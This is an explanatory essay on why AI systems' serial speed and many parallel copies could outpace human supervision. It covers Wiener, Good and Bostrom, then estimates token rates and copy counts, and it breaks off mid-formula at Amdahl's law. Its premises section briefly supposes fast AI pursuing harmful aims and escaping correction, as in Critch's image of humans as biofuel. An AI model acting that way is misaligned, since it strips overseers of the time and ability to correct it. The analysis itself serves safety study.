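# Why the speed of computers matters for AI risk: serial speed, parallel copies and compressed experience

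## The argument from speed, stated step by step

Computers can do some kinds of mental work much faster than people can. They can also run many copies of a program at once, each with all the abilities of the original. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued from these facts that people may be unable to keep up if machines come to do much of the thinking behind important decisions, including how to build the next machines. A mistake may spread or become permanent before anyone notices it, understands it and decides how to fix it. This argument from speed is one of the oldest reasons for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. It differs from the more familiar worry that machines will outwit people, though writers often confuse the two.

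### Tokens, copies and two kinds of speed

Much of the present debate concerns large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To write, a model runs all the text so far through its layers, the successive stages of arithmetic that make up a neural network. Each run, called a forward pass, produces one new token in the basic method. The program adds that token to the text and starts another pass. A 300-word answer therefore takes about 400 passes, which must happen in order because each one needs the token from the pass before it.

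A trained model is a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run many instances of the model at once, called parallel copies, and give each its own task.

Faster hardware and more copies both get more done per hour of wall-clock time (time as an ordinary clock measures it). Faster hardware raises serial speed, which is how quickly one running system completes a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding copies raises only throughput, the total work that all the copies do per unit of time. If one copy writes 50 tokens a second, a thousand copies have a throughput of 50,000 tokens a second, but a single line of reasoning 5,000 tokens long still takes 100 seconds unless someone finds a way to split it up. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of looking for a fact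 on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

### Where the argument comes from

The part of the argument about supervision comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that a machine can outdo people at a task without being cleverer than they are, because it works faster and more precisely. People may come to understand how the machine did the task only long after it has finished, when criticism is too late to matter. He thought human understanding of a machine has to develop as fast as the machine's performance to avoid disasters. He returned to the theme often, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) describes speed as the most basic of his reasons for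 doubting that people could stay masters of their machines.

The part about AI development goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often leave out this condition, as the philosopher David Chalmers does in *The Singularity* (2010).

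Good's famous passage is about ability, not speed. Elsewhere in the paper, he guessed that computers would reach perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate, but he still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel".

Bostrom gave the speed version its usual name in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence, as EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines it, has the abilities of an ordinary human mind and works at many times the pace. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a brain detailed enough to behave as the brain does, running on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage. At 10,000 times human speed the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it gets through a millennium of intellectual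 work in one working day, and the sum is about right, since eight hours times a million comes to 913 years. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Bostrom imagines it watching a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours. (That is a little generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which at 10,000 times speed comes to an hour and a quarter.)

Bostrom argues for factors of this size by comparing the components of brains and computers, in an excerpt that forms the body of AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz). A modern processor ticks about 2 billion times a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times as often. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second at most, while electronic processors can communicate by light, at 300 million metres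 a second. Bostrom concludes that whatever a brain does in under a second cannot involve much more than a hundred operations in sequence, so it has to do a vast number of things at once. Many useful algorithms do not divide up that way, and a fast serial machine outperforms the brain on those.

The comparison invites the reply that a neuron's pulse may do far more than one tick of a processor. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tries to allow for this. Take a billion transistor switches a second against a hundred neural pulses a second, and suppose that reproducing one pulse takes a thousand switches in a row. The machine's advantage shrinks from ten million to

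10⁹ ÷ (10² × 10³) = 10⁴,

or 10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, and it should not be read as an estimate for any existing system, because, as the title of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* has it, clock rates measure something else.

### Faster is not the same as cleverer

Speed is one of three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that can be broken into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing the book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, illustrates the speed and collective forms with Einstein, who took a decade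 to develop general relativity. A speed superintelligence might develop it within an hour of first thinking about spacetime, while a collective one would resemble a team of Einsteins.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had defined superintelligence more narrowly, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This objection is about latency, the delay between starting an operation and getting its result. A very large group can have immense throughput and still be slow to answer.

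Chalmers also keeps the two ideas apart, and assumes that more speed with no other change does not count as more intelligence. This seems right, because running a mind faster when it lacks the ability for a task mostly makes it fail sooner. However, Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind could use its extra time to design a cleverer one. In his terms, the three forms differ in their direct reach but have the same indirect reach.

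Popular versions of the argument tend to blur the distinction between speed and quality of thinking. An article in Scientific American warns that people will be unable to control superintelligent AI because it will already have thought of anything they think of, "a million times faster than us". This combines a claim about how fast the AI thinks with a claim about how well it thinks. A machine that was only faster would have had time to consider many countermeasures, but whether it found the right ones would depend on the quality of its thinking.

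### The slow-motion video

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, turned to the speed argument because concrete stories about AI risk weren't persuading people. They would ask him for an example of how things go wrong, think of a way to prevent that particular story, and stop worrying. So he began by showing them a video of people on a station platform in extreme slow motion, barely moving. He then asks them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster than people do, which for those systems amounts to ten million years. One second of human hesitation would last almost four months for them, and people would look to them roughly as plants look to people.

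Critch wants listeners to see how much could happen between one human decision and the next, so that they start thinking of routes to disaster themselves. He says he tried the plant comparison on about 30 people and showed half of them the video. All of them seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and those who saw the video spent longer coming up with their own ideas. This is a casual observation by the person making the argument, and it concerns whether the comparison persuades people, not whether it is accurate.

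One viewer worked out that if the camera ran at 1,300 frames a second and the playback runs at 50, the video slows the scene about 26 times, far less than ten million. Several of Critch's readers found a ten-million-fold speedup implausible for a whole thinking system, and others objected that thinking faster doesn't make machines move or build things faster. But one of the doubters said the argument mostly holds at a factor of 100, and this looks correct. At 100 times human speed, a machine would do 800 hours of work in an eight-hour day, or twenty ordinary working weeks, so a committee that meets once a month would still fall far behind.

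### The six premises

Stripped of teacups and station platforms, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems can do a unit of cognitive work in less wall-clock time than people.
2. Running more copies multiplies the work done in that time.
3. AI systems can pack years of practice into much less wall-clock time, and copies can share what they learn.
4. AI systems can test and improve their own work quickly.
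5. These advantages make AI development itself faster.
6. Human understanding, review and decision do not speed up to match.

Conclusion: errors may pass unnoticed, or spread, before people can correct them.

Human beings reproduce slowly, and children inherit none of what their parents learned. By contrast, Bostrom noted in a short piece published by Edge, each new copy of an artificial intellect could start with all the knowledge of its predecessors. In his book, he imagines a billion copies of a program pooling their databases, so that every copy has what any of them learned in the past hour. He adds that this needs a common format for memories, which the first brain emulations would lack. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has also stressed how easily AI models share what they learn, according to MIT Sloan. Copying also has a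 drawback, because copies made from one file all have the same faults.

Quick testing depends on what Bostrom calls editability, the fact that researchers can experiment more freely on software than on a living brain. They can change a number in a program, run it and compare the results. With a brain emulation, they could add neurons to one region to see what happened.

The step to faster AI development has a striking idealised form, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that AI systems take over the research at human speed. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year by the clock, the one after that six months, and so on:

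2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but thinks the reasoning still gives some reason to expect speeds far beyond the human range. The series assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, and that thinking is the only thing that limits how fast the work gets done. *Superintelligence 6* records that the writer Kevin Kelly rejects the second assumption because he expects slower processes to become the bottleneck. A milder version of the argument, without infinite speed, requires only what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point past which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it.

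Clark (2024) discusses Caltech research on how slowly people think and treats that slowness as relevant to AI risk, but the argument does not depend on any particular figure for it. The argument compares two stretches of wall-clock time. Let *H* be the time people need to notice an error, understand it, decide on a response and carry it out. Let *D* be the time from the error to the point where nobody can undo the damage. People can correct the error only if *H* is less than *D*. Faster AI shortens *D* whenever the damage spreads through the AI's own work, as when one program writes faulty code and a thousand others build on it. If the damage has to wait for something slow, *D* may hardly change. Automation can also lengthen *H*. Wiener warned, in a passage excerpted in *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, that automation takes away the operator's understanding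 of how the machine reaches its conclusions at the time when intervention could still help.

High throughput causes a different problem. Even if each error leaves plenty of time for correction, a thousand copies may produce more work than anyone can read. If nobody notices an error, *H* never begins.

A reader can also reject one premise without rejecting the rest. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development can still accept the worry about supervision, because it depends only on fast work, many copies and slow reviewers. Wiener's argument did not assume an intelligence explosion. If AI does speed up its own development, supervision becomes harder, because people have less time to study each system before the next one arrives.

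### The premise that speed does not supply

To reach a conclusion about harm, the argument needs the further premise that the systems make harmful errors, or pursue harmful aims, at least some of the time. If a fast system reliably did what people want, it would do more of it, sooner, and being unable to check its work would be uncomfortable but not dangerous. Critch assumes the further premise when he imagines fast systems viewing slow humans as a possible source of biofuel. Good's word "docile" points to the same missing premise, and Koch makes the point explicitly in his review. In his view, the danger depends on a machine's ultimate goals, and even a narrow program told to maximise investment returns by any means could start a war if war were profitable.

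The version with harmful aims needs a separate argument about how AI systems get their goals, and speed contributes nothing to that argument. The version with errors needs much weaker assumptions. A clerk who makes 100 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong makes one bad decision every 100 days. A thousand copies of an equally careful program, each working 100 times as fast, would make ten million decisions a day and get 1,000 of them badly wrong. Whoever deals with the serious mistakes would then face one about every minute and a half instead of one every 100 days.

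## How fast AI systems think compared with people

Premise 1 is that AI systems can do a unit of cognitive work in less wall-clock time than people. A processor ticks about ten million times for every pulse of a neuron, but Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch (a group that tracks trends in AI), argued in January 2024 that this ratio has very little to do with how fast an AI system thinks. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he calculated how long real chips take to produce one token and got a speed of about 50 tokens a second, which is faster than a person writes but nowhere near ten million times faster.

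### From clock ticks to tokens

Language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. A GPU's clock ticks roughly once a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), but useful work takes more than one tick. On the A100, the Nvidia chip in Erdil's example, it takes about 30 ticks to reach the nearest store of fast memory and 200 to 350 to reach the next one. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which combines the signals entering a layer with the layer's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Because the delays add up, an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second, or µs) for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and about 100 µs for one big enough to keep the chip busy.

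Erdil's typical large model has around 100 layers with at least two matrix multiplications each, and every multiplication needs the result of the one before. One token therefore takes

200 × 100 µs = 20 milliseconds (ms),

which allows 50 tokens a second. The chip can process text for many users during those 20 ms, but none of them gets their own text any faster.

Fifty tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute, and skilled readers manage 250 to 350, so Erdil's description of this rate as not too far from human reading speed understates it. The 20 ms figure also assumes that the operator wants to keep the chips busy, and a token could take less time otherwise. At 4.5 µs each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 ms, or about 1,100 tokens a second, but most of the chip's capacity would go unused.

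Erdil also compared total computing power. The estimate he used puts the brain at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. Language models of the time needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so computing power equal to the brain's could run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that these models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could do far more in parallel.

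### Whether fast parts make a fast thinker

One reader replied that a neuron's pulse isn't the timescale of a thought either, so if clock ticks are misleading, pulses are too. Erdil agreed and took this as another reason to drop the comparison. The same reader also objected to counting the brain's operations. Engineers can measure a chip's operations per second from outside, but the figure for a brain is a guess about its internal workings, and another method might produce the same answers with far fewer operations.

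Another reader, an engineer who works on AI chips, imagined future hardware that gives every weight in a model its own multiplying circuit, much as every connection in a brain has its own synapse. By his count, an H100 has about 560,000 multipliers, which it uses over and over. A model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 contains, but he reckoned it would run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Erdil answered that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross that distance would limit the chip to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer would spread the circuits over some 10,000 chips with optical links, which keeps each chip's clock fast. But the delay between chips remains, and a token still has to pass through every layer in order. The engineer also doubted that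 anyone would build the machine, because slower systems that share their hardware among many users earn more from the same silicon.

The argument resumed over Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives the same 10,000-fold advantage as its online supplement and allows a thousand transistor operations for each neural pulse. One critic called this an egregious error, and others thought a thousand operations far too few, since a single circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers contains about 5,000 logic gates with four transistors each. Defenders replied that the thousand refers to consecutive steps, each of which can involve any number of transistors. A multiplication takes around eight clock ticks, so a thousand ticks are enough for more than a hundred multiplications in a row, which seems plenty for one pulse. At least one critic withdrew the objection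 after hearing this.

If the defenders are right about the passage, the dispute is over *s*, where a machine needs *s* times as many steps in a row as a brain to do the same piece of thinking. If each of the machine's steps is *r* times as fast as the brain's, the machine finishes *r* ÷ *s* times as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares put *s* at 1,000 for the sake of argument, but Erdil's figures imply about 2.4 million for the systems of 2024. An A100 GPU takes 20 ms to produce one token, which is about 28 million clock cycles. A person thinking at about eight tokens a second (an assumption defended below) takes around 120 ms per token, which is enough time for 12 of the brain's pulses at 100 a second. The GPU therefore used about 2.4 million cycles for each pulse, which reduced its speed advantage from a factor of 14 million to about six.

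One reason *s* is so large is that brains need remarkably few steps. According to *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, the brain recognises an object in under 300 ms with about ten transmissions from neuron to neuron, while artificial networks for the same job have many more than ten layers. No physical law requires a machine to use 2.4 million ticks per pulse, so the engineers are right that machines have room to get faster. But nobody has built such machines yet, and the speed of the ones people use depends on more mundane factors.

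### What limits a single stream of tokens

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, replaced his rough calculation with a detailed model of how chips spend their time when generating text. In its simpler version, the chips spend part of the time for each token reading weights from memory or doing arithmetic, whichever takes longer, and the rest waiting for one another.

A GPU keeps a model's weights in memory chips next to the processor and has to fetch them again for every forward pass. An H100 needs about 24 ms to read its full 80 gigabytes. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights, fills 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a pass on one H100 takes at least 4.8 ms and a single stream can't exceed about 210 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take less than a fiftieth of a millisecond, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the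 time while it waits for weights.

Operators use the chip's idle time to serve other people. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a small 16-layer network running on one A100. With a single input, reading the weights takes 330 µs and the arithmetic takes 1.6 µs. With a batch of 256 inputs, reading takes 350 µs and arithmetic takes 400 µs. The two overlap, so the whole pass takes 400 µs, and the chip does 256 times the work in about a fifth more time. Past a certain batch size (295 tokens for the chip in *How fast can an LLM go?*), arithmetic becomes the limit and each extra user slows everyone down.

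To speed up one stream, an operator can split each matrix among several GPUs so that each reads only its share of the weights. In Steinhardt's example, four GPUs cut the time per layer from 25 µs to about 6. But the GPUs then have to combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start, which happens about four times per layer in a standard design. Each hop from one chip to the next takes about a microsecond, and the number of hops grows with the square root of the number of chips. Adding GPUs therefore shortens the reading and lengthens the waiting, and at some point it makes the model slower. Erdil calculates where that point lies for H100s and short texts:

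- Llama 3 8B is fastest on 11 GPUs, at 966 tokens a second.
- Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion weights, is fastest on 26 GPUs, at 234 tokens a second.
- GPT-4, if an unofficial account of its design is right, is fastest on 173 GPUs, at 56 tokens a second.

Real services will probably be slower than these ceilings, because the ceilings come from the simple version of the model and operators often prefer to serve tokens more cheaply. Still, that version's rule of thumb, that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, fits measurements well. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 ms per token at best. Adding layers slows a model more than widening them does, because a wide layer can be spread over more chips, while layers must run one after another.

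Another technique, called speculative decoding, can get several tokens out of one pass of a large model. A model writes one token at a time, but it can read existing text all at once. So a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and replaces that token with the right one. If the small model guesses four tokens and gets the first three right, one pass yields four tokens. The technique works best on predictable text, where more of the guesses are right.

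### Buying speed with throughput

Whoever runs a model can therefore partly choose its speed. Steinhardt found a simple rule for how much throughput is lost by running a model faster. Each matrix can be divided into a grid of square blocks, with one GPU per block. If the operator shrinks the blocks by a factor of *k* along each side and the batch by *k* as well, each GPU has only 1/*k*³ of the arithmetic to do. GPUs handle such small pieces at 1/*k* of their former rate, so the model runs *k*² times faster. The faster system uses *k*² times as many GPUs, and each GPU contributes 1/*k* as many tokens per second. With *k* = 5, hardware that ran 125 copies of a model could run a single copy 25 times as fast.

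Steinhardt calculated that a forward pass through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google's DeepMind, could take as little as 0.7 ms on a large cluster of A100s, while a person takes about 250 ms to read a word. In 2023 he forecast what large language models would be like in 2030, including how many copies could run and how quickly they could pool what they learned. His median guess was that a model would process words at five times human speed, with a 50% chance that the true figure would fall between 0.5 and 20 times. Paying five times as much per operation could make the model 25 times faster, raising its speed from five to 125 times that of a person.

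Erdil asked why companies don't serve their models much faster if speed is so cheap. His answer is that chips have to wait for one another, which Steinhardt had mentioned as an eventual limit and then left out. A pass of 0.7 ms would mean about 1,400 tokens a second, while Erdil's ceiling is 234 for Llama 3 70B, a model the size of Chinchilla, on a newer chip. The *k*² rule seems sound for modest speed-ups on GPUs, but it fails well before the large speed-ups that make it striking.

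Prices give a loose check on Steinhardt's rule. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists speeds up to 2.5 times normal, and Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* puts the price at double. Under the rule, a speed-up of 2.5 means *k* ≈ 1.6, so the cost should rise about 1.6 times. Prices surely depend on demand as well as cost, but the two figures are roughly similar.

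### Token rates in 2026

Much larger speed-ups have come from replacing the GPU. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a service for a small group of customers that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the Standard rate. Cerebras supplies the hardware, making each chip from an entire silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many chips. Its explanation of the gain (Cerebras, 2026) matches Erdil's analysis. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory right beside its 900,000 cores and can read from it at 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the rate of an H100. Sol is too big for one wafer, so each wafer holds a few complete layers and passes its results to the next. This arrangement avoids most of the waiting that limits large groups of GPUs.

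According to Cerebras, the weights and numerical precision are the same as on OpenAI's ordinary service, so the extra speed shouldn't reduce quality. All these figures come from the companies selling the service, and "up to" means the average is probably lower.

The startup Taalas has gone further and built something close to the engineer's imagined machine, on a small scale. In early 2026, Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* announced a chip with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, wired into the silicon. Taalas claims 17,000 tokens a second for each user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 in a trial of the company's chatbot, compared with about 230 for the same model on Nvidia's H200 and 1,936 on Cerebras hardware. It also notes that nobody independent had benchmarked the chip. The model dates from 2024 and is small enough to run, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist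 computer. Taalas also had to round the weights to three or six bits, which Bajic admits makes the answers somewhat worse. A chip for a frontier model, one of the most capable available, is due in the winter.

To compare these rates with people, Steinhardt took 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought and 1.33 tokens per word. A person then thinks at

380 × 1.33 ÷ 60 ≈ 8.4 tokens a second.

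Dividing a model's tokens per second by 8.4 gives its speed as a multiple of human speed. OpenAI doesn't give the Standard rate for Sol, but it works out to about 54 tokens a second (750 ÷ 14). The fastest OpenAI model in the table is GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model for programming. OpenAI says it reaches more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras*.

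| System | Tokens a second, one stream | Origin of the figure | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | Measurement for Steinhardt's forecast | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 54 | Implied by OpenAI | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to 134 | Implied by OpenAI | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | Vendor claim, OpenAI | 89 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | Vendor claim, Neowin | about 120 |
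| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas chip | 17,000 | Vendor claim, Bajic | about 2,000 |

Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 has held up well so far. Four years early, the standard service already runs at about the five times human speed he expected, and the premium service gets most of the way to 125 times. He had in mind many GPUs working inefficiently, but the gain came from another kind of chip. Erdil's January 2024 estimate of 50 tokens a second still describes the standard service in 2026, which is a little surprising. Faster hardware has gone partly into larger and better models instead of faster ones.

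### How far latency could fall

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks all these numbers are far from the limit. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a demonstration in which a 70-billion-weight Llama model on Cerebras hardware finished a task in 1.5 seconds, and lists ten ways to cut the time. Some change the task, such as using a programming language so compact that a whole program fits into a few tokens. Some change the model, by compressing long chains of written reasoning into a few forward passes, merging several layers into one wide layer, or rounding the weights. The rest involve hardware, where engineers could run chips hotter by immersing them in coolant, wire the weights into the silicon, use an optimiser to merge the layers into a single circuit of logic gates, or compute with light. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if all of this together cut the time from 1.5 seconds to about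 10 milliseconds.

That is a factor of 150, and no single step sounds absurd. But nobody has combined them, and several make the model smaller or cruder, which usually makes its answers worse. The Taalas chip, which appeared after Gwern wrote, has both the speed and the loss of quality. Gwern argues that speed can help recover some of that quality. If ten fast copies run side by side and another model picks the best answer, the group may perform like a model ten times the size.

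In a contest, speed can take the place of intelligence. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape the human hand is starting to form. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, could beat people just by controlling its units faster, and researchers slowed such programs down to make the games more interesting. These examples suit situations in which the first to react wins. They apply less well to a difficult proof, where a wrong answer is no more useful if it comes sooner. Gwern grants that substituting speed for intelligence becomes unfavourable at the extremes, and doubts that anyone would often need complicated programs within milliseconds.

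### Why a token is a poor unit of thought

The figure of 89 times human speed depends heavily on the estimate that people think at 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens a second. Steinhardt chose 380 partly because it is near several other human rates. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300, and can follow speech at about 400. The estimate comes from research on inner speech, which found that people think in short fragments, not whole sentences. Written out in full, the same thoughts would run to about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. By this measure, Ultrafast is only eight times as fast as a person, and Standard runs at a little over half of human speed.

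It isn't obvious which rate is fairer. Models mostly write in full sentences, which favours the higher one, but some of what they write is finished work, which takes people much longer than thinking does. One of Erdil's readers calculated that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, easily a hundred times what an average programmer writes. He added that the models of early 2024 could mostly produce only routine code at that rate.

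Models can also use many more tokens than a person on the same question. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning about a question that takes a person two minutes. At the Standard rate, it needs more than six minutes. On Ultrafast it needs 27 seconds, which makes it four or five times faster than the person rather than 89 times. A model that learned to reason in a tenth of the tokens would answer ten times faster on the same hardware, but its token rate would not change.

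Tokens per second does not measure how well a model thinks. In April 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote more than three times as fast as GPT-4 but was a much weaker model. The smallest model that Steinhardt's colleague timed, with 70 million weights, wrote over 500 tokens a second on a single A100, about 60 times human speed, but it was too weak for serious thinking. A program that picks tokens at random would be faster still. Erdil points out that ranking models by tokens per second would imply that a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. He thinks it is fair to say that GPT-4 "thinks faster" than GPT-3.5 on hard tasks, because it reaches a good answer where GPT-3.5 does not.

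### Comparing whole tasks

The best way to deal with the calculator example is to compare times only on tasks that both sides can do, preferably the harder ones. A calculator and GPT-4 can both multiply, and the calculator is faster, but a calculator can't write a legal brief at all, so there are no times to compare. One of Erdil's critics judged on this basis that the models of 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than people at the tasks both could do. This was an informed guess rather than a measurement, but it doesn't depend on any theory of how much thought a token represents.

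Some people in the discussion went further and claimed that once a machine can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. Erdil's counterexample was chess. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to match Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Programs on ordinary computers could reach that level only with far more time per move than he took. (Another participant doubted that they could match him even then, because people choose which lines of play to explore so much better that they may gain more from extra time than those programs did.) Erdil also thought the claim was misleading because people tend to announce that a machine has mastered a task only when it beats experts at the usual pace, so slower successes are overlooked. Computers later became much faster at chess, which suggests that the slow phase can be short, but a system that searches through many possibilities to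 solve a hard problem could go through such a phase again.

People often confuse a model's speed with its "time horizon", a measure reported by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes successfully half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of ten hours might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes, or it might take all night. The time horizon measures how large a task the model can manage, so it helps to identify the work on which a comparison of speed makes sense. When it grows, premise 1 applies to more kinds of work even if no chip gets faster.

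Faster token generation speeds up whole tasks by less than the token rate suggests. Cerebras compared Ultrafast with the standard service on tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments in law, finance, engineering and other fields. Ultrafast finished them 5.6 times as fast, although it generates tokens 14 times as fast. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose very difficult academic questions involve less waiting for other software, it was 6.9 times as fast. These are again Cerebras's own figures, but the company has no reason to understate them.

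The tasks probably sped up less than the writing did because steps like running programs and loading web pages take as long as before. If the model wrote tokens 14 times as fast throughout but finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast, then writing tokens took about 88% of the original time and everything else took 12%. After the speed-up, everything else takes almost two thirds of the total time. Even a model that wrote instantly would finish these tasks only about nine times as fast as the standard service.

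Token rates can also overstate the speed difference between models. In another Cerebras test, reported by tbreak, Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Their accuracy was comparable. Ultrafast was about seven times faster in this test, although Cerebras rates it as 11 times faster.

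Premise 1 still holds if it is limited to tasks that a model and a person can both do to a similar standard. On many of these, a 2026 model gets through a chain of reasoning several times as fast as a person, and on special hardware perhaps tens of times as fast. Factors in the thousands apply to small models that can't do much of this work, and factors in the millions apply to hypothetical machines. If the Standard service works at six times human speed, it does about 50 hours of human work in an eight-hour day, a little more than one working week. Multiplying by the 5.6 that Cerebras found on professional tasks gives a factor of about 35, or seven weeks of work in the same day.

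## What many copies at once can and cannot replace

One copy of a leading 2026 model, on the fastest hardware, may do about seven weeks of professional work in a day. According to Premise 2, running more copies multiplies the work done in that time. Whether it does depends on how many copies a developer can run and how much of the work the copies can do in parallel.

### Where the copies come from

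Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Each token of training text requires a forward pass and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computation as writing three trillion. When training ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run copies of the model.

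In his forecast for 2030, Steinhardt estimated how much thinking a model could do with the computing used to train it. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ for a forward pass, which produces one token. The training computing would therefore be enough for about 9 × 10¹¹ passes. At 500 tokens a minute, his estimate of the speed of human thought, that comes to 3,400 years of thinking around the clock.

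For 2030 he expected a training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many. Part of the increase goes into a bigger model, which costs more to run. Under a rule known as Chinchilla scaling, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. The ratio of training cost to running cost then also grows with the square root, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also four times too big for its budget, and correcting this gives another factor of four:

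3,400 × 180 × 4 ≈ 2.5 million years.

Steinhardt then lowered the 180 to about 100, mainly because developers may run short of good training text. His final figure was 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a 50% chance that the truth lies between 0.4 and 10 million. (His rounded factors actually multiply to about 1.4 million, but with a range that wide it hardly matters.)

He imagined 1.8 million copies, each working at five times human speed, finishing all this in 2.4 months. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* calculates that it would take around 40 million people working normal hours to do the same work in the same time. That is nearly the labour force of Germany, and more than all the software engineers in the world.

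The 1.8 million years measures an amount of computing, though, not how soon a developer could use it. Steinhardt allowed for a training run of up to 1.2 years. A developer that took that long would need six times as much hardware to do the same amount of computing again in 2.4 months. The estimate also depends on how fast people think, which is uncertain. If they think at 4,200 words a minute rather than 380, it falls to about 160,000 years.

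Developers already run copies by the thousand. OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced its claimed proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a programming environment.)

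### Steps that have to wait

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what extra processors can do, and it applies equally to extra copies of a model. If a fraction *s* of a task has to happen in sequence and *N* copies share the rest perfectly, the task gets done

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

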